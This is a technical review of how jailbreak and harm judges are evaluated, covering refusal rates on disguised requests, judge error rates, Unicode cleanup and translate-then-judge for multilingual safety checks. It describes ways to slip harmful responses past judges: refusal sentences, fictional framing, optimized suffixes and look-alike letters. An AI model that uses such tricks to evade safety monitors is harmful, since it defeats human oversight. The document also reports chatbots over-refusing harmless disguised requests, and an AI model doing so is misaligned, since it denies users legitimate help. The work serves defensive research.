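| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The four models' refusal rates are within 8 points of one another on disguised harmful requests, where Llama looks the safest, but differ by as much as 69 points on disguised harmless ones. When requests were written in look-alike letters, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones at the same rate, while Qwen refused harmful ones three times as often as harmless ones.

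Much of Llama's loss came from the announcement. When the same sentence came before requests in ordinary letters, Llama refused 83 of the 100 harmless ones, while Qwen refused only 12. The result also depends on the disguise. With the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics, Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests, so it still distinguished between them to some extent. Each count is out of 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between 30 and 99 is far too large to be due to chance.

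A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared an early and a final training stage of Tülu 3. When requests were written in look-alike letters, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99 to 94, which could be chance, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 79 to 48. The final model was therefore much better at telling the two apart, which the harmful requests alone would not have shown. Zhang and colleagues also read eleven papers on disguised attacks in full, and only one reported how often harmless text in its own disguise was refused or flagged.

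The study's prompted jailbreak judge labeled 61% to 70% of the responses to plain harmless requests as successful attacks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of responses that were not refusals. The judge was detecting whether the model had answered at all, and Zhang and colleagues discarded its results.

### Judges against human labels

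Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 responses from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their judge. That judge was one of the four, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short rubric. Gao then took the harmful responses that each judge had caught and added text around them in four ways: a refusal sentence, friendly small talk, an educational introduction, or a line presenting the response as a character's speech in a thriller. The false positive rates below follow from his precision and recall figures.

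| Judge | Detection | Precision | False positive rate | Caught, then passed with at least one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge (guard model) | 97% | 84% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 65% | 81% | 13% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 17% | 94% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 6% | 89% | 1% | 100% |

Gao concludes that the trained classifier flags too many harmless responses, while the prompted judges miss too many harmful ones. This describes the two Qwen judges well, but Phi-3.5-mini made nearly as many false alarms as the HarmBench judge and still missed a third of the harmful responses, so it was worse at that operating point. It is unclear whether the Qwen judges are better or worse than the HarmBench judge, because a judge that flags 1% of harmless responses and one that flags 16% are working at very different thresholds.

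*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several conversation turns, gives some independent support for the pattern. In its human check, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A prompted GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often.

The last column of the table gives the share of responses for which at least one of the four additions changed the judge's verdict. For Phi-3.5-mini that share was 57%, and the additions worked 32% of the time on average. For Qwen2.5-7B the refusal sentence alone reached 83%, and the other three changed no further verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after resolving five disagreements, found that all 80 responses were still harmful. The HarmBench judge resisted these additions, but when Gao used its weights to search for a 20-token string to add to each response, the judge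 passed 21 of 30 responses that it had confidently flagged.

These results warrant caution because the HarmBench judge was tested on the kind of data it was built for, Gao did not tune the rubric for the prompted judges, and the two Qwen judges had initially caught only 47 and 16 harmful responses.

The same HarmBench judge did far worse in a larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked four chatbots with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches. Human labellers scored 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, four judges averaged only slightly better than a coin flip. The HarmBench judge's accuracy, which was 90% on Gao's responses, fell as low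 as 45% on Llama's answers to direct requests.

Moving the threshold would not have fixed these judges. For JailJudge, another guard model, the AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. Having the judges vote did not help much either, because on some behaviours almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The sampling explains part of the difference from Gao's results. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22% (the paper's text has the percentages the wrong way round). StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the audit. The near-chance accuracy applies to this flagged sample, and accuracy on all of a chatbot's responses would be higher. Both studies also used responses in ordinary language, so neither measures a gap between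 plain and wrapped text.

Schwinn and colleagues also show how a judge's false alarms can be counted as successful attacks. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will flag at least one of 20 harmless responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. Best-of-suite figures have the same weakness whenever a judge, rather than a person or the design of the test, determines which items are harmful.

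Both papers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This is safe only if precision comes from data with a similar share of harmful responses. Suppose that an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time and the HarmBench judge keeps the error rates from Gao's test. It would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would bring that down only to 17%. A standard formula from medical screening uses both error rates and recovers the 5%:

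true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection − false positive rate)

It still requires error rates measured on responses like those in the new test.

### Checks for a claimed improvement

A paper that claims to have made a judge more robust should pass five checks.

1. It tests harmless text in the same wrapper, on similar topics and of similar length. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues compared each guard with a rule that blocked the same number of requests by length alone. Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless requests better than the rule by 32 points in look-alike letters, but by only 14 when the words were in reverse order. The guard under test should also have no part in choosing the harmless items. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) criticises an earlier study for keeping only images that the guard had already passed, which made a false positive rate near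 zero inevitable. On harmless text chosen to be difficult, a guard in the newer study blocked 76% to 81%.

2. It compares the old and new judge at the same false positive rate, including a low one if the judge is meant for live filtering.

3. It includes wrappers that the developers did not train on. The guard from Oblakov and colleagues missed 4% of harmful requests in plain Russian and 31% after an informal rewrite, which was absent from its training and gave the highest miss rate of any change they tried.

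4. People label a sample of the same responses, under written criteria. *GuidedBench*, which reviewed 37 jailbreak studies, found that guidelines written for each case cut the variance between evaluators by at least 76%. Raw agreement with people is not enough, because it can be high by chance when most items have the same label. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of one chatbot's responses, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.145. It also helps to see which labels the judge confuses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, and found that its judge took many refusals for compliance but seldom the reverse.

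5. It tests responses as well as requests, in the format that the judge will receive in use. On their final test set, Oblakov and colleagues' guard missed 9% of the attacking requests and 22% of the harmful responses. Even the second figure may not carry over to a live system, because the test presented each response to the guard as if a user had written it.

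## How much does cleaning up the characters recover?

Canonicalization rewrites a text by fixed rules before the judge reads it, so that different spellings of a word become identical. It works on altered characters but not on ciphers, translations or stories, because rules about single characters can't turn those back into plain English.

When the cleanup rules fully undo an obfuscation, the judge receives the original text. For example, WildGuard missed every harmful request written in full-width letters, which one standard cleanup step converts to ordinary letters. Cleaning can also help when a guard reads text containing invisible characters but still lets it through.

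How much cleaning up the characters recovers depends on how many tricks the rules cover, and its drawbacks depend on how the rules change undisguised text. The available measurements come from requests and related classifiers, not from harm judges reading responses.

### The five steps

The table takes one harmless sentence through the whole procedure. The sign ▯ marks an invisible character, and the letter in bold is Cyrillic.

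| Step | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Disguised text | T▯h▯e s**о**up ｉｓ v3ry h o t. |
| 1. Remove invisible characters | The s**о**up ｉｓ v3ry h o t. |
| 2. Apply compatibility normalization (NFKC) | The s**о**up is v3ry h o t. |
| 3. Map look-alike letters to Latin ones | The soup is v3ry h o t. |
| 4. Turn numbers back into letters | The soup is very h o t. |
| 5. Repair the spacing | The soup is very hot. |

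The cleaner removes invisible characters first because the later rules depend on neighbouring characters. A rule that changes a 3 only between two letters would miss the one in "v▯3ry". The last two steps also depend on each other. A cleaner may have to repair the spacing in "h 0 t" before changing the zero, because a rule for digits inside words will not change a zero that stands alone.

### Why NFKC leaves a Cyrillic letter in place

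Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number. The Latin o is U+006F and the Cyrillic о is U+043E, so a computer treats them as unrelated even though they look alike.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines NFKC as replacing each character with simpler ones wherever the standard lists an equivalent, then joining letters and accents back together. NFKC turns a full-width s into s, the single character ﬁ into f and i, and ¼ into 1/4. Each pair represents "the same abstract character" or sequence of characters in different forms. Look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters belong to different alphabets, so the standard lists no equivalence between them and NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged. NFKC also never changes basic English letters, digits or punctuation, so it leaves the 3 in "v3ry" unchanged.

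Matching letters by appearance takes a different table, which the Unicode Consortium publishes with its report on ways to detect security problems. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, an article by the developer paultendo, says the table covers about 6,565 characters and stresses that it is meant for detection, not rewriting text. The same developer's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* describes the intended use, in which a program reduces two names to "skeletons" and compares them, so a website can stop someone from registering "аdmin" with a Cyrillic first letter. The order of steps 2 and 3 matters for the 31 characters on which the table and NFKC disagree. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, but a rule based on appearance might turn it into f.

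Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared NFKC with look-alike mapping on a classifier that detects AI-written text. When they replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes, 41% of the texts passed as human. That figure was still 41% after NFKC but fell to 2% after look-alike mapping, which recovered 95% of the lost detection.

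This evidence comes from an AI-text detector, which responds to style, whereas a harm judge responds to meaning. Look-alike letters disrupt both in the same way, by splitting familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 76% of formal human writing even without an attack, and Creanga and Dinu did not report how mapping changed that rate.

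A second study of AI-text detectors, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), did apply the disguises to both human and AI-written texts. It set each of nine detectors to flag about 1% of ordinary human texts. One detector flagged 98.5% of human texts when they contained invisible characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning. Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their original performance. With look-alike letters, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Cleaning can therefore restore detection and also reduce false alarms on harmless disguised text, whereas lowering the threshold cannot do both.

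### A test on a safety classifier

The most direct evidence comes from a small Polish classifier that labels text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) altered 520 harmful requests in six ways and ran the classifier with and without a cleaner. The cleaner replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, removes spaces inside words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and ordinary numbers unchanged.

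The classifier's macro F1, the plain average of its F1 scores for the five categories, was 0.496 on the unaltered requests. A second measure was how many of its predictions changed when a request was altered. The classifier makes five predictions per request, one for each category.

| Change to the requests | Macro F1, raw | Macro F1, cleaned | Predictions changed, raw | Predictions changed, cleaned |
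|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Numbers for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several changes together | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the alterations lowered macro F1 by about 9 points, and cleaning recovered 6.9 of them, or about three quarters. Cleaning completely reversed the look-alike letters but recovered only about half of the loss from the combined attack, which a determined attacker would choose. Górski and colleagues did not try to restore missing accents, because a program cannot determine for certain where they belonged.

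The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so the test could not show whether cleaning causes false alarms. The F1 figures are also less stable than the counts of changed predictions, because 97% of the requests concern crime and the other four categories make up four fifths of the average despite having few examples.

Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because they themselves applied the six alterations that the cleaner reverses, and the classifier had already been trained on three of them. The result shows that the cleaner works on tricks its developers thought of, but not how well it would work against an attacker who looks for one they missed.

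### Tricks the cleaner was not built for

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested a cleaner on twelve Unicode tricks it was not written to handle, among them soft hyphens, Greek look-alikes, full-width letters and combining accents. They had written the cleaner for a different set of attacks, including zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, and froze its code before producing results on any others. The attacks targeted Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, such as the sentiment of a customer's message.

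Without a cleaner, one version of Laya lost 34.9% of its previously correct answers to these tricks. The fixed cleaner reduced the loss by about a third, to 23.7%. A second cleaner, written with the list of tricks in mind, reduced it to 1.5%.

Khan and Akhil P attribute much of this difference to what the developer knew, and they treat the second result as an upper bound. The methods also differ. The first cleaner removes zero-width spaces and maps Cyrillic letters, while the second applies NFKC and removes whole classes of characters, such as all format and control characters, so it can catch characters its developer never thought of. A harm judge's cleaner should work by class where it can. Look-alike letters don't form such a class, so a cleaner has to list them.

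Neither cleaner measurably changed Laya's accuracy on ordinary text, even though about a fifth of the 566 test items were in languages other than English. Training Laya on texts with altered characters, instead of cleaning them, reduced the losses from the twelve tricks by 3.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the fixed cleaner.

### Cleaning the training data as well

Cleaning a judge's training data to match the cleaned text it will see can shrink the dataset. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *DeBERTa-ConPara* when they cleaned the training data for an AI-text detector. Much of that data came from RAID, a benchmark that contains each article in its original form and in attacked versions. Cleaning turned some of the attacked versions back into exact copies of the originals, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 distinct ones remained,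 a loss of 35.4%.

Mady and colleagues trained one version of the detector on raw data and another on cleaned data, then tested both on raw and cleaned text. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each version detects when it also flags 1% of human-written texts.

| Training data | Raw text at test | Cleaned text at test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

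The detector trained on cleaned data did badly on raw text because its training data contained no examples of the attacks. It caught 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw data raised these figures to 86% and 74%, and also cleaning the text at test time raised both to 97%.

It is much less certain that raw training data help when the detector receives cleaned text. The difference is 2 points, but three training runs of the same configuration varied by nearly 11 points when only their random starting point changed. The difference was 7 points for a version of the detector with extra hand-made features. The safer conclusion is that raw training data protect the judge when cleaning fails or is skipped. An operator who cleans incoming text loses little, if anything, by keeping raw data in the training set.

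### Flagging disguised text without repairing it

A program can also detect a disguise that it has no rule to undo. A language model's tokenizer has single tokens for common words but splits unusual strings into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this to flag encoded requests by their average number of characters per token. In one of its examples, a 613-character passage of English takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a Caesar cipher is just as long but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

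Across 16 kinds of character change, Khan and Akhil P found that Laya tended to lose a larger share of its right answers when the change increased the number of tokens more (rank correlation 0.96). For example, adding a zero-width space after every character made Laya lose 72% of them.

Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, using Base64, binary code, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and numbers in place of letters. For each of four tokenizers, they looked for the number of characters per token that best separated plain prompts from encoded ones. These thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92, and accuracy was at least 99% for every encoding. The check adds almost no computation, since a model has to split the text into tokens anyway.

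It still makes mistakes on plain text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% on four very different encodings, which suggests that most of the errors came from the plain prompts that all four comparisons shared. If so, it wrongly flags about 0.8% of plain prompts.

Languages such as Chinese and Arabic are harder to distinguish from encoded text because they also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer to recognise them. It splits Chinese characters into fragments that, when decoded one at a time, produce more characters than the original text. This separates Chinese from Base64, but they did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic. To detect a short encoded passage inside ordinary text, they average the characters per token over a sliding window of a few tokens.

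A low average suggests that a text is encoded, but it doesn't show that the text is harmful, since a password or a block of data in a harmless answer could also produce one. The check is therefore more useful for choosing which texts to decode or send to a more capable judge than for deciding which to block.

### What the rules damage

Mady and colleagues describe the computational overhead of their cleaner as negligible. On two benchmarks without disguised text, their detector performed almost identically with and without the cleaner.

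Those benchmarks contain English prose, and each step of the procedure can damage other kinds of text. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because some of the distinctions it removes carry meaning, such as the difference between 2⁵ and 25. Removing invisible characters breaks the normal spelling of Persian, which uses one of them inside words. Removing accents, which some cleaners do to defeat stacked accent marks, turns the Spanish *año* (year) into *ano* (anus), which could mislead a judge of sexual content. Repairing spaces can destroy the indentation that determines what a Python program does. Turning numbers into letters can hide harm, since it could change the name of the explosive C4 to "Ca".

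Look-alike mapping can garble Russian text in the same way that the wrapper garbles English. If a cleaner replaces every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one in "Суп горячий" ("the soup is hot"), the result looks the same on the screen but mixes two alphabets within each word, and the judge receives tokens that were rare in its training data. The fixed cleaner in *Antares-Smaug* reduces this risk by mapping Cyrillic letters only inside Latin-script words. An attacker can get around that rule with words made entirely of look-alikes, such as "соре" for "cope".

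A longer table of look-alikes doesn't solve the problem either. Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 pairs with the full Unicode table, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic English characters. The full table reversed 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for the short one, but it brought no overall gain in detection. It also altered 15% of undisguised documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and increased false alarms for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. One cause is that the full table can turn a disguised capital I into a lowercase l, which looks right to a person but is the wrong letter.

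Cleaning damages only the judge's copy, since the user receives the original response. An operator can have the judge read both versions and flag the response if either verdict is "unsafe". The judge then sees the C4 in a plain response intact in the original, and can read a disguised word in the cleaned copy. The second reading is needed only when cleaning has changed something. Shill and Nandi measured a rate of 3% for their short table, which would add about 3 readings per 100 ordinary English documents, though a service with many Persian or Russian users could need far more.

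Shill and Nandi describe an earlier AI-text detector, by Sai Teja and colleagues, that cleans its input and gives the classifier the difference between the raw and cleaned text. A harm judge could use the same signal, since Cyrillic letters inside English words are unlikely to be accidental. But a judge trained to treat the difference as a sign of harm could end up flagging harmless text, like the Llama chatbot that refused almost every request in look-alike letters, harmless or not.

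## Should a response be translated before it is judged, or judged in its own language?

A character table can map a Cyrillic о back to a Latin o, but it can't translate Thai into English. For a response in another language, a developer can either have the judge evaluate the original text or first have a translation model turn it into English, an approach known as translate-then-judge.

Both methods miss some harmful responses. A judge may understand Thai poorly, and a translator may drop the part of a response that made it harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge detects 90% of harmful responses in English and that the harm survives translation in 85% of cases. If the judge misses every response whose harm was lost in translation, translating first detects 0.85 × 90% = 76.5% of harmful responses. At the same false positive rate, translating helps only if the judge would detect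 fewer than 76.5% in the original language. The better choice can therefore vary by language and change when a developer replaces the judge or the translator.

### What a translation has to preserve

Translate-then-judge relies on the translator to keep the harmful detail, without refusing to translate it or softening it, and to add nothing. Idioms can break this. For example, a Spanish-speaking mother who tells a misbehaving child "Me voy a quitar la chancla" is jokingly threatening a smack with her flip-flop, but the literal translation, "I'm going to take off my flip-flop", loses the threat. A literal translation can also create a threat, as when the German good-luck wish "Ich drücke dir die Daumen" becomes "I'm pressing your thumbs". Good translation systems handle common phrases like these, but they are more likely to fail on the slang of one city or on a threat that depends on a local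 event.

Technical instructions contain fewer idioms and seem to translate well. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate 296 English web pages into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. The pages gave direct help with harmful acts. Two other models checked whether the translations kept the action, target, constraints and usable detail, and each model accepted at least 97% of the translations. However, the checkers may read Igbo poorly.

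*PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced a guard model for 17 languages, also tested translation with human annotators. Three annotators labelled each of 50 texts per language, a mix of requests and responses, as harmful or safe in both the English original and the translation. The majority labels for the two versions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between annotators was only 0.46, so labels varied much more between annotators than between versions. The same people labelled both versions, which may have raised the 0.94. Both studies translated from English, whereas a judge's translator has to translate into English, from text that a chatbot wrote in another language.

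A general-purpose language model used as a translator may refuse to translate harmful text. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to change the names and places in requests about violence and crime, and in several cases it refused. If a translator did the same, the judge would receive the refusal instead of the harmful response and would probably pass it. The operator therefore has to check that the output is a translation.

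### The case for translating

The strongest argument for translating is that many judges are much better in English. WildGuard's F1 score, for example, was 30 points higher on English responses than on Arabic ones in the Qwen Team's comparison. With translation, one English judge can serve every language, so the operator chooses one set of thresholds and updates one model. Translation also allows responses in other languages to count under a rubric, like HarmBench's, that counts only English ones.

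In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) attacked six chatbots in five-turn conversations in seven languages. They translated each response into English with Amazon's translation service, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the translation. By the fifth turn, the judge had found at least one unsafe response in 41% of the English conversations and 71% of the Japanese ones, averaged over the six chatbots.

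Singhania and colleagues judged responses only in English, citing earlier work to support their claim that language models perform better in it. They did not test this on their own responses, so translation errors could account for some of the 30-point difference. False alarms also add up over a conversation, as they do over repeated Best-of-N attempts, because a flag on any of the five turns counts as a successful attack.

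A model's general ability in a language may also be a poor guide to how well it judges safety in that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges' scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well they judged safety in the same languages.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six prompted judges the same responses in English and in five machine translations. On responses to requests about violence, crime and similar topics, the judges' agreement with one another about safety (alpha) was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. In French and Arabic it was as high as in English. Judges can agree and all be wrong, but the pattern suggests that English has an advantage over some languages and not others.

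### X-Guard: a translator in front of a small judge

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a complete translate-then-judge system for 132 languages. It works in three steps:

1. A language detector sends English text straight to the judge and all other text to the translator.
2. The translator, a version of the mBART-50 model, turns the text into English.
3. A judge with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment and then labels the text safe or unsafe.

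Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models were trained on little harmful text and might translate it badly. So they translated about 39,000 chatbot responses with Google's translation service and fine-tuned the translation model mBART-50 on a million of the resulting examples. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 40 in the languages it already covered and from 4 to 19 in the new ones.

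Another of their measures suggests that the tuned translator still broke the rule against adding anything. Translation edit rate is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. After tuning, it averaged 373% in the languages that mBART-50 already covered and 343% in the new ones. Rates above 100% are possible only when the output is longer than the reference, so the translator probably repeated itself on some texts. A few very long outputs could account for these averages.

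The main test used 500 responses from a chatbot without safety training. A jury of other models had labelled the English versions, and Upadhayay and Behzadan then translated the responses into the other languages. X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% over the 132 languages. They also compared it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which read the responses without translation, in the languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports:

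| Language of the responses | X-Guard, accuracy | Llama Guard 3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Across the seven languages other than English, X-Guard averages 77.8% and Llama Guard 3 averages 79.3%, so a smaller system with a translator roughly matched a larger guard without one. But X-Guard's average in these languages was 19 points below its English score, compared with 13 points for Llama Guard 3. Part of X-Guard's lead in English may come from its judge having been trained on labels from the same kind of jury that labelled the test data.

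X-Guard's worst results in the table are in French and Spanish, which machines usually translate into English well. The 27-point loss in French therefore probably reflects a fault in this translator or language detector, and a better one might avoid most of it. The test also made translation easier than in practice, since the foreign text was itself translated from English. Accuracy combines missed harm with false alarms, so these figures do not show how much of the robustness gap X-Guard closes.

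Mixed-language text was tested only in requests. Upadhayay and Behzadan wrote 100 prompts in the style of the Sandwich Attack, which places a harmful question between two harmless ones in other languages. Half contained no harmful question. X-Guard, which is designed to recognise this layout and translate the questions one at a time, labelled 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support any of the five languages used (Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese), so the difference may be due more to the languages than to the mixing.

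### The case for judging the original

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) had GPT-4o judge responses in ten languages without translating them first, unlike Singhania and colleagues. Preliminary experiments had shown that judging was more accurate this way, but they report this in a single sentence with no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or which languages it applied to.

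To verify GPT-4o's labels, Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 responses in each language except Swahili, for which they had not yet found a speaker. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.76 in Chinese, and between 0.70 and 0.72 in German, Korean, Telugu, Arabic, Turkish and Bengali. They call these figures inter-annotator agreement, which normally means agreement between people, but present them as a check on the judge. If the figures compare GPT-4o with people, the judge did about as well in Telugu as in German, which would be good evidence for leaving responses untranslated, but if they only compare people with one another, they don't measure how well GPT-4o judges.

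Nawal and colleagues are clearer on this point. One native speaker per language scored 400 responses on the same five-point scale as GPT-4o. The speaker and GPT-4o gave the same score to 85% of responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Agreement corrected for chance, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.72 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.73 in Hindi. By this measure, GPT-4o judged Chinese and Hindi responses as well as English ones without translation.

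A newer judge gave similar results in European languages. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyping requests for chatbots that accept speech. Native speakers labelled 250 of the chatbots' responses, 50 in each of five languages, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The table compares two judges with these labels. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses, with controversial responses counted as unsafe.

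| Language | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| French | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| German | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With the help of five labelled examples in the language it was judging, GPT-5.5 stayed within 7 points of its English score in every language. Qwen3Guard, a much smaller guard model, lost 12 points in Italian but gained 3 in Spanish. With 50 responses per language, two or three verdicts can move a score by several points, so the ranking of the languages is uncertain. If GPT-5.5 can do no better than its English score, even a perfect translation could not have raised its scores in these languages much.

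Qwen3Guard's small lead in Spanish may be noise, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* also found that the best judge in one language was not always the best in another. An evaluator who picks a judge by its results on English data may miss the best one for Spanish.

Few evaluators check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges for safety and many other tasks. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some checked only English, where a judge is least likely to fail. Eight reported no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages (those with little text or labelled data to train on). The survey recommends checking a judge in every language it will be used for.

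### One response, two verdicts

A judge may give a response and its translation different verdicts if the translation loses something that matters or the judge reads one language better than the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, on responses about violence and crime, each judge's safety verdicts matched across the six language versions 85% to 97% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (alpha) ranged from 0.37 for Cohere's Command A to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

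The correction matters even more for the other responses in the study, which gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped make automated decisions. GPT-4o-mini was 100% consistent on these because it gave every response the same safety verdict in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw consistency, 80%, but the highest alpha, 0.58.

Gemini labelled one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The Hindi verdict was arguably better. The study had no human labels, so it could not establish which language generally produced more accurate verdicts.

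Samway, Takagi and colleagues' comparison in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) is closer to translate-then-judge, because the chatbots wrote their responses in the other languages. The responses discussed whether a government action that limited people's rights was acceptable, and a judge scored them from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). For their main results, Samway and colleagues translated the responses into English before scoring. To check this step, they had Gemma 3 27B score both the originals and the translations.

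The two sets of scores were close for most languages and models. For Zulu, the scores moved towards endorsement after translation, and more fell at the extremes of the scale. Samway and colleagues suggest that translation had lost information. If a translator drops a qualification such as "only for as long as the emergency lasts", a conditional endorsement becomes a strong one. But Gemma may also read Zulu poorly and give middle scores when unsure, in which case the scores for the translations would be more accurate. The comparison had no human labels to test either explanation against.

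Nawal and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmfulness. GPT-4o labelled both the original responses, in low-resource languages, and English translations of them by NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. The two labels matched for 72% to 95% of responses, depending on the test. For Igbo and Swahili, they added a second translation from Microsoft's Azure service, and all three labels matched for only 60% to 86%. The verdict can therefore depend on which translator is used, as well as on whether the response is translated at all.

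Responses in these languages are also more likely to be broken. Nawal and colleagues used another model to classify harmless responses from four small chatbots that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 52% were unusable or blamed language difficulties. Chatbots usually write Igbo worse than Chinese. A translator that turns garbled Igbo into fluent English could show the judge clearer instructions than the user received, and the judge might flag a response that was of no use to anyone.

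A study that settles the question would need to give the same judge the same responses with and without translation, and compare both sets of verdicts with labels from native speakers who read the originals. It would need to include both harmful and harmless responses, and languages such as Igbo and Zulu, in which the two methods disagree most. No such study seems to be available. Nawal and colleagues come closest, but their human labels cover English, Chinese and Hindi, while their comparison of original and translated responses covers the low-resource languages.

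### What translation costs

The most obvious drawback of translating first is that it requires a second model. X-Guard's translator accounts for only about 0.7 billion of the system's 3.7 billion parameters, but it adds more delay than its size suggests. A guard model that returns one word can read a 500-token response in a single pass, while a translator has to write the whole response out in English, token by token, before the judge can start. English responses skip this step, so the delay affects only people who use other languages.

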